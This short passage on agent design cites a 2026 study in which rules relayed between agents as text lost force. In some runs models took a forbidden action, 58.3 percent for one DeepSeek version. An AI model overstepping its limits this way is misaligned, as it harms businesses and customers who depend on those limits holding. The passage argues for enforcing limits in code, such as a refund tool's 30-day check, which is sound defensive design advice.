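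The most dangerous mistake is to replace a gate with an instruction. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens to a rule when one agent passes it to another as text. The rule lost its binding force in 2.9 to 70.4 percent of runs, depending on the model. With one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, 58.3 percent of runs ended in the forbidden action, while GPT-5.4 never took it. A shop using a model that behaves like GPT-5.4 might see no harm from removing the gate until it switched to a cheaper model. The shop can safely drop the code that tells the agent when to look up the refund policy, as long as the payment tool still enforces the 30-day limit.
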